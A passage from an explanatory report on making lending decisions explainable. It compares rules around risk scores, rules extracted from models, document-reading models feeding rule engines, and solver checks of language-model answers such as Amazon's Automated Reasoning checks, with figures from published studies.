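|---|---|---|
| Policy rules before and after a score | The rules, the score and the cut-off | How the facts produced the score |
| Rules extracted from a trained model | None of the steps behind the decision | The model's whole calculation |
| A model reads documents and a rule engine decides | Everything after the facts reach the engine | How the model got the facts |
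| A language model answers and a solver checks | The check | How the model reached its answer, and how text became logic |

### Rules around a score

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who is bankrupt. It then uses a tree ensemble to estimate everyone else's risk of default and refuses those above 10 per cent. Finally, it applies a rule refusing anyone whose debt payments would exceed half their income. Of 1,000 applicants, the lender refuses 100 for bankruptcy, 200 for their estimated risk and 50 for their debt payments.

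The trace gives a complete reason for 150 of these 350 refusals. For the other 200, it ends with a line such as "estimated risk 14 per cent, limit 10 per cent", and the lender needs an after-the-fact method to explain the risk estimate.

The final rule can limit the damage from a model's mistakes. The two-input network described earlier rates people with six years of credit history as safer when they take on more debt. A rule capping debt payments at half of income stops the lender from approving them at 60 per cent, and the trace would record that they passed the score test but failed the rule. The mistake remains below the cap, where someone with payments at 49 per cent of income would still get a better score than an otherwise identical person at 39 per cent.

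Rules applied before the score also affect the model by limiting its training data, and no single trace shows this effect. If the lender has always refused bankrupt applicants, its records contain no loans to them. If it drops the rule, the ensemble will still score bankrupt applicants, but with no similar past cases to base the scores on. Reviewers therefore need to know which rules were in force when the lender collected the training data, as well as which apply now.

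### Rules extracted from a model

A lender may instead want rules that describe the model itself. To extract them, it runs the model on many cases and has a program search for short rules that reproduce the results. The usual measure of success is fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{cases where the rules and the model give the same result}}{\text{all cases}}.$$

With a fidelity of 95 per cent, the rules give a different result from the model in 500 out of 10,000 decisions. In some of those cases, the model may have refused an applicant whom the rules would approve. A letter quoting the rules to that applicant would describe a policy under which they should have got the loan. The lender can find these cases by running both the rules and the model, but it still has no explanation for them.

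Overall fidelity can also be high when the rules explain none of the refusals. If the model refuses only five applicants in 100, a single rule that approves everybody has a fidelity of 95 per cent. The lender should therefore measure fidelity separately among the people it refused. Even when a rule and the model both refuse an applicant, the rule may not show the model's reason, because it may test for debt when the model's decision depended on late payments.

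*Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models* (Fabbretti, Pasquino and colleagues, 2026) tests rule extraction with data on 50,718 small and medium-sized Italian firms from 2015 to 2024, of which 6,695 defaulted. Each firm has one record per year of accounts, so only about 1.4 per cent of the records came just before a default.

Because so few firms defaulted, the researchers used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of defaulting firms and the share of healthy firms that a model classifies correctly. Random guessing scores about 0.5. XGBoost scored 0.901 and logistic regression 0.551, a much bigger gap than in the loan studies described earlier. However, they coded categories such as region and industry as ordered numbers, which suits tree-based models such as XGBoost better than logistic regression, so the gap is weak evidence against readable models in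 general.

To explain an XGBoost model, the program began with 120 candidate rule sets. It altered thresholds, swapped rules between sets and kept the best results, repeating this for up to 500 rounds. It favoured sets that matched the model's output and used the inputs that a separate attribution method identified as important.

The average fidelity was 0.856. This figure is also balanced, so it averages the rules' agreement with the model on firms the model flagged and on firms it cleared. On that average, the rules gave a different result from the model about 14 per cent of the time.

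The researchers sampled 21 of the rules and published five. One flags any firm that is at least nine years old and has a cash flow of no more than 2 per cent of its assets, as well as any firm aged nine to 40 with accumulated losses above 8 per cent of assets. An analyst could apply this rule in a minute, but it can't flag a firm younger than nine. If XGBoost flagged an eight-year-old firm, the bank would need another explanation.

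The evidence from Fabbretti and colleagues supports the claim that their rules often reach the same result as the model, but not their stronger conclusion that the rules accurately replicate its logic. The five published rules make economic sense, but the researchers preferred rules with the most informative inputs when choosing them, and a rule can make economic sense without matching how the model works.

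A bank should also check how well the extracted rules predict defaults by themselves. If they do almost as well as the model, the bank can let the rules make the decisions, and their trace will then be an exact record.

### ReasonX

*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a tool that lets people put conditions on an explanation. ReasonX works on a decision tree, which can be the lender's actual model or a surrogate fitted to an opaque model's outputs. The tool turns every path through the tree into a set of inequalities, adds the user's conditions and solves them together. A lender could ask for the smallest change that would get the applicant approved if income stays at 4,000 and the credit history can't get shorter. If no change meets the conditions, ReasonX returns no answer.

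In the main tests, each tree asked at most three questions, so it contained no more than eight rules. The researchers fitted one surrogate tree to the whole of each opaque model, and also a separate tree to invented cases similar to each applicant. They used 100 test cases from each dataset:

| Credit dataset | Fidelity of the single tree | Fidelity of the separate trees | Cases where a separate tree gave a way to reverse the decision |
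|---|---|---|---|
| South German Credit | 76.7% | 95.2% | 65 of 100 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 98.3% | 87.4% | 100 of 100 |
| Default Credit Card Clients | 92.1% | 99.4% | 96 of 100 |
| Australian Credit Approval | 90.5% | 99.1% | 80 of 100 |

On the South German data, the single tree's result differed from the model's for almost one applicant in four. The separate trees matched the model much more often, but for 35 applicants they contained no path to the opposite decision. State and colleagues attribute the missing paths to invented cases that were too similar to the applicant, so the model gave them all the same decision.

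Deeper trees improve fidelity only a little. On a personal income dataset, allowing five questions instead of three raised fidelity from 92.1 to 94.8 per cent, while the maximum number of rules rose from eight to 32.

ReasonX can test a suggested change on the opaque model itself, which is a sensible safeguard against poor fidelity. But the test is valid only for the current version of the model. State and colleagues imitated retraining by fitting one tree to each half of the income data. One person needed a capital gain above 5,095.50 to change the first tree's prediction and above 5,119 to change the second's. If that person had relied on the first tree and reached 5,100, the second tree's prediction would not have changed.

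Extracted rules can also stop matching a model after retraining. Stan and colleagues list this "surrogate drift" as a typical problem, so the bank has to extract and test its rules again whenever the model changes. State and colleagues haven't yet tested ReasonX with users and stress that their examples don't represent real-world conditions.

### Reading documents into facts

A learned model can also extract facts from documents and leave the decision to a rule engine. It might take five facts from an applicant's payslips and bank statements: income, debt payments, length of credit history, missed payments and any bankruptcy. The engine then applies the lender's rules to these facts and keeps a trace of the reasons for its decision.

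Suppose the model reads each fact correctly 98 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent of each other. The chance that all five are correct is

$$0.98^5 \approx 0.904.$$

In about 960 of 10,000 files, the trace would therefore start from a wrong fact, even though the system applied every rule correctly.

In practice, mistakes may cluster, for example in blurred scans. If all five facts went wrong together, only 2 per cent of files would be affected. If no file contained more than one mistake, the figure would be 10 per cent, so assuming independence comes close to the worst case. The number of facts matters more. With 20 facts, a third of files would contain a mistake. For 99 per cent of five-fact files to be free of mistakes, the model would have to read each fact correctly 99.8 per cent of the time.

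A wrong fact doesn't always change the decision. If the model reads the applicant's income as 4,100, debt payments are still 44 per cent of income and the refusal stands. But if it reads 18 months of credit history as 81, the short-history rule no longer applies. The bank can measure how often the model gets facts wrong, and how often those errors change the decision, by having staff read a random sample of files and rerunning the engine on their figures.

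Unlike an opaque score, this design lets people check the model's output without understanding the model. If the trace includes "debt payments 1,800, bank statement, page 3", a credit officer can open page 3, and an applicant who receives the figure in a letter can dispute it. For this to work, the lender has to store the page reference with each fact.

The advantage disappears if the "facts" are judgements. Suppose the model labels an applicant's employment unstable, and a rule requires the lender to refuse anyone with unstable employment. The trace is short and accurate, but the decision depends mainly on the model's judgement. A lender could move nearly the whole credit decision into a "fact" like this. It would be better for the model to copy the dates of each job and for the lender to write a rule that uses them to define stable employment.

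*Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, documentation from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, similarly advises customers of a related service against rules that require the language model to compute or interpret a value. Yet in one of its examples, the model converts "2 years" of employment into 24 months. A lender can avoid even this kind of conversion by having the model copy the date a credit account opened and letting the engine count the months.

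### Checking an answer against a policy

In the fourth design, a language model answers and a solver then checks the answer against a written policy. Amazon has sold a service of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, since August 2025. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues), written mostly by Amazon staff, explains how it works.

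First, a language model splits the policy document into passages and translates each into variables and logical rules. The software sends malformed rules back for repair and merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. Experts can then review the rules in a structured form of English and test them on examples. For the two-rule lender, the result might be:

$$\text{payments} > 0.4 \times \text{income} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{overcommitted}$$

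$$\text{overcommitted and history} < 24 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{declined}$$

When a chatbot answers a customer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into the same variables. By default, the service continues only if all three translations have the same logical meaning. The solver then checks whether the answer follows from the rules and the customer's facts.

If the chatbot tells the applicant with payments of 1,800 to expect a refusal, the verdict is "valid" because the answer follows from the policy. If it promises approval, the verdict is "invalid". If it promises approval once payments fall to 1,600, the verdict is "satisfiable", meaning that the answer could be true or false. The policy lists one ground for refusal but doesn't guarantee everyone else a loan. The solver would therefore catch the mistake a lender makes when it looks only at the rules behind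 one refusal.

Solvers are also good at finding combinations that people and language models miss. An and colleagues give the example of a park with discounts, fees and prepaid credits. A pensioner with 35.40 dollars asks whether that is enough to get in, and a chatbot says no. Two Claude models from 2025 gave the same answer, but the solver found a way to use credits that brought the price down to 35.34 dollars.

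An answer the solver marks "valid" is guaranteed to follow from the policy only if the translations are right, and the solver cannot check whether they are.

Suppose the language model writes "overcommitted or history under 24 months" where the policy has "and". The applicant meets both conditions, so a test on this case gives the correct refusal, but someone with the same debts and ten years of credit history would be wrongly refused. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, studied mistakes like this, which leave the solver's verdict unchanged. Their test set of 950 translations included 260 that gave the expected verdict but weren't logically equivalent to the reference version. These examples show that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct translation, though their share of the test set doesn't show how often such mistakes occur in use. The researchers,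 some of whom work at Amazon, trained a language model to detect the faulty translations. It ranked a correct translation above a faulty one about 96 per cent of the time.

The policy itself may also be unclear. An and colleagues used software to translate an airline's refund policy into rules. The policy first refuses refunds to people who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but later makes exceptions, including for passengers the airline wouldn't let on board. The software turned these passages into contradictory rules. Another clause offered refunds after a five-hour delay but didn't make clear whether passengers who still travelled could claim.

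*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that translates the same requirement several times and treats conflicting translations as a sign that the wording is unclear. This check would miss a mistake that appeared in every translation. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), an ordinary program checks the form of translated rules, but a language model judges whether they keep the original meaning.

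Even a correct translation may leave something out. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim permission to submit homework late. The service might mark the claim valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. A lender's policy would need a similar variable for forged payslips, and somebody would still have to detect the forgery.

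### What Amazon's figures mean

AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeats the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

The company's own paper gives a very different impression. An and colleagues tested the service on 563 answers to questions about written policies, three times each, using translations that no expert had reviewed:

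| | Service's verdict: valid | Any other result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 | 558 |

The service recognised only 14.9 per cent of the correct answers, and its overall accuracy was 42.4 per cent. Of its 179 "valid" verdicts, ten (5.6 per cent) were wrong. The paper's headline figure of 99.4 per cent is for "soundness", which counts those ten mistakes as a share of all 1,689 decisions, so a checker that never approved anything would score 100 per cent. An and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and report the other measures too. The advertised figure is qualified by "up to" and may come from a different test, but a bank shouldn't expect the service to recognise 99 per cent of correct answers.

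Three language models acting as judges, without logic, were wrong in 30 of their 396 approvals, or 7.6 per cent. They also recognised more than twice as many correct answers as the service that used logic. On this test, the logic made approvals somewhat more reliable but left the service unable to confirm many correct answers.

In its defence, Amazon says a firm can send unconfirmed answers to staff or have the language model revise them. This seems a reasonable way to run a chatbot, since a wrong promise about a loan can do more harm than a delay. In a test with policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of valid answers from 9 to 46 per cent. But the service judged the revised answers itself, so the increase doesn't prove that 46 per cent were correct.

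Several hours of expert review of the airline policy rules raised the share of correct answers that the service recognised from 25 to 45.5 per cent. The service approved none of the 18 bad answers, but with so small a sample, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be about 15 per cent. The reviewers had also seen about two-thirds of the test cases while improving the rules.

*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025), a study from outside Amazon, examined how well people can review rules of this kind, using policies that control who may use files and programs in the cloud. Language models explained the policies fluently but not precisely enough to rely on. The researchers built a tool that derives a summary from the policy's logic and uses a language model to simplify it. On the hardest task, the tool raised reviewers'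 accuracy from 39 to 93 per cent. The researchers didn't test Amazon's service, but their result suggests that a bank's experts need better help than a chatbot's description of the rules.

A bank that uses Amazon's service can log the translated answer, the rules that support it and the policy version. The log is good evidence that the answer agrees with the policy, but it doesn't show how the language model reached the answer, which may have had little to do with those rules. In the study of loan files described earlier, religion affected some approvals while the stated reasons concerned debt. If a policy lets staff decide borderline cases either way, the solver will find both decisions consistent with the policy, and the log will contain nothing about religion.

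The check is therefore most useful where the policy already determines the outcome, but a rule engine could decide those cases by itself. The language model is still useful for interpreting the question and wording the reply.

Some systems translate rules into logic but don't use it to check the model's answers. *VERAFI* (2025) describes a financial assistant that receives the translated rules in its prompt to guide its reasoning. This may improve its answers, but the record then contains the rules and an answer, with no proof that the answer follows from the rules.

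### Are these systems explainable by design?

Researchers call systems that combine neural networks with rules or logic neurosymbolic, and often describe them as explainable by design. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies that brought symbols such as rules into deep learning. In 79, researchers extracted rules or similar descriptions from a trained network, in 71 they used existing knowledge to guide training, and in 123 they combined networks and symbolic reasoning in one system. The review supports the general aim, but it found that few studies tested explanations on people and only a minority made explicit links to policies or risk controls. Researchers therefore call these systems explainable mostly because of how they were built, with much less evidence about whether people can use the explanations.

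A bank can test whether a rule contributed to its decisions by removing the rule and rerunning past cases. If the bank deletes the 24-month rule from an engine that decides on facts from documents, the engine will no longer refuse applicants whom only that rule had excluded. Deleting a rule extracted from an opaque model changes no decisions, because the model makes them all. Deleting a rule from the solver's policy may change the verdict on an answer, but the language model would still have written the same answer.

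When a system places rules around a score, deleting a rule helps explain a refusal only if that rule refused the applicant. Deleting the bankruptcy rule affects the 100 people it excluded but does not explain why 200 others failed the score.

The test is harder to apply to a network that developers trained to respect a rule, for example by penalising it for each violation. Removing the rule means training the network again, which may change many other decisions. The network may also break the rule for some applicants, since a penalty only discourages violations. Stan and colleagues recommend that researchers report both a system's accuracy and how well it satisfies its constraints. A bank would need the second figure for its own applicants before telling any of them that the rule decided their case.
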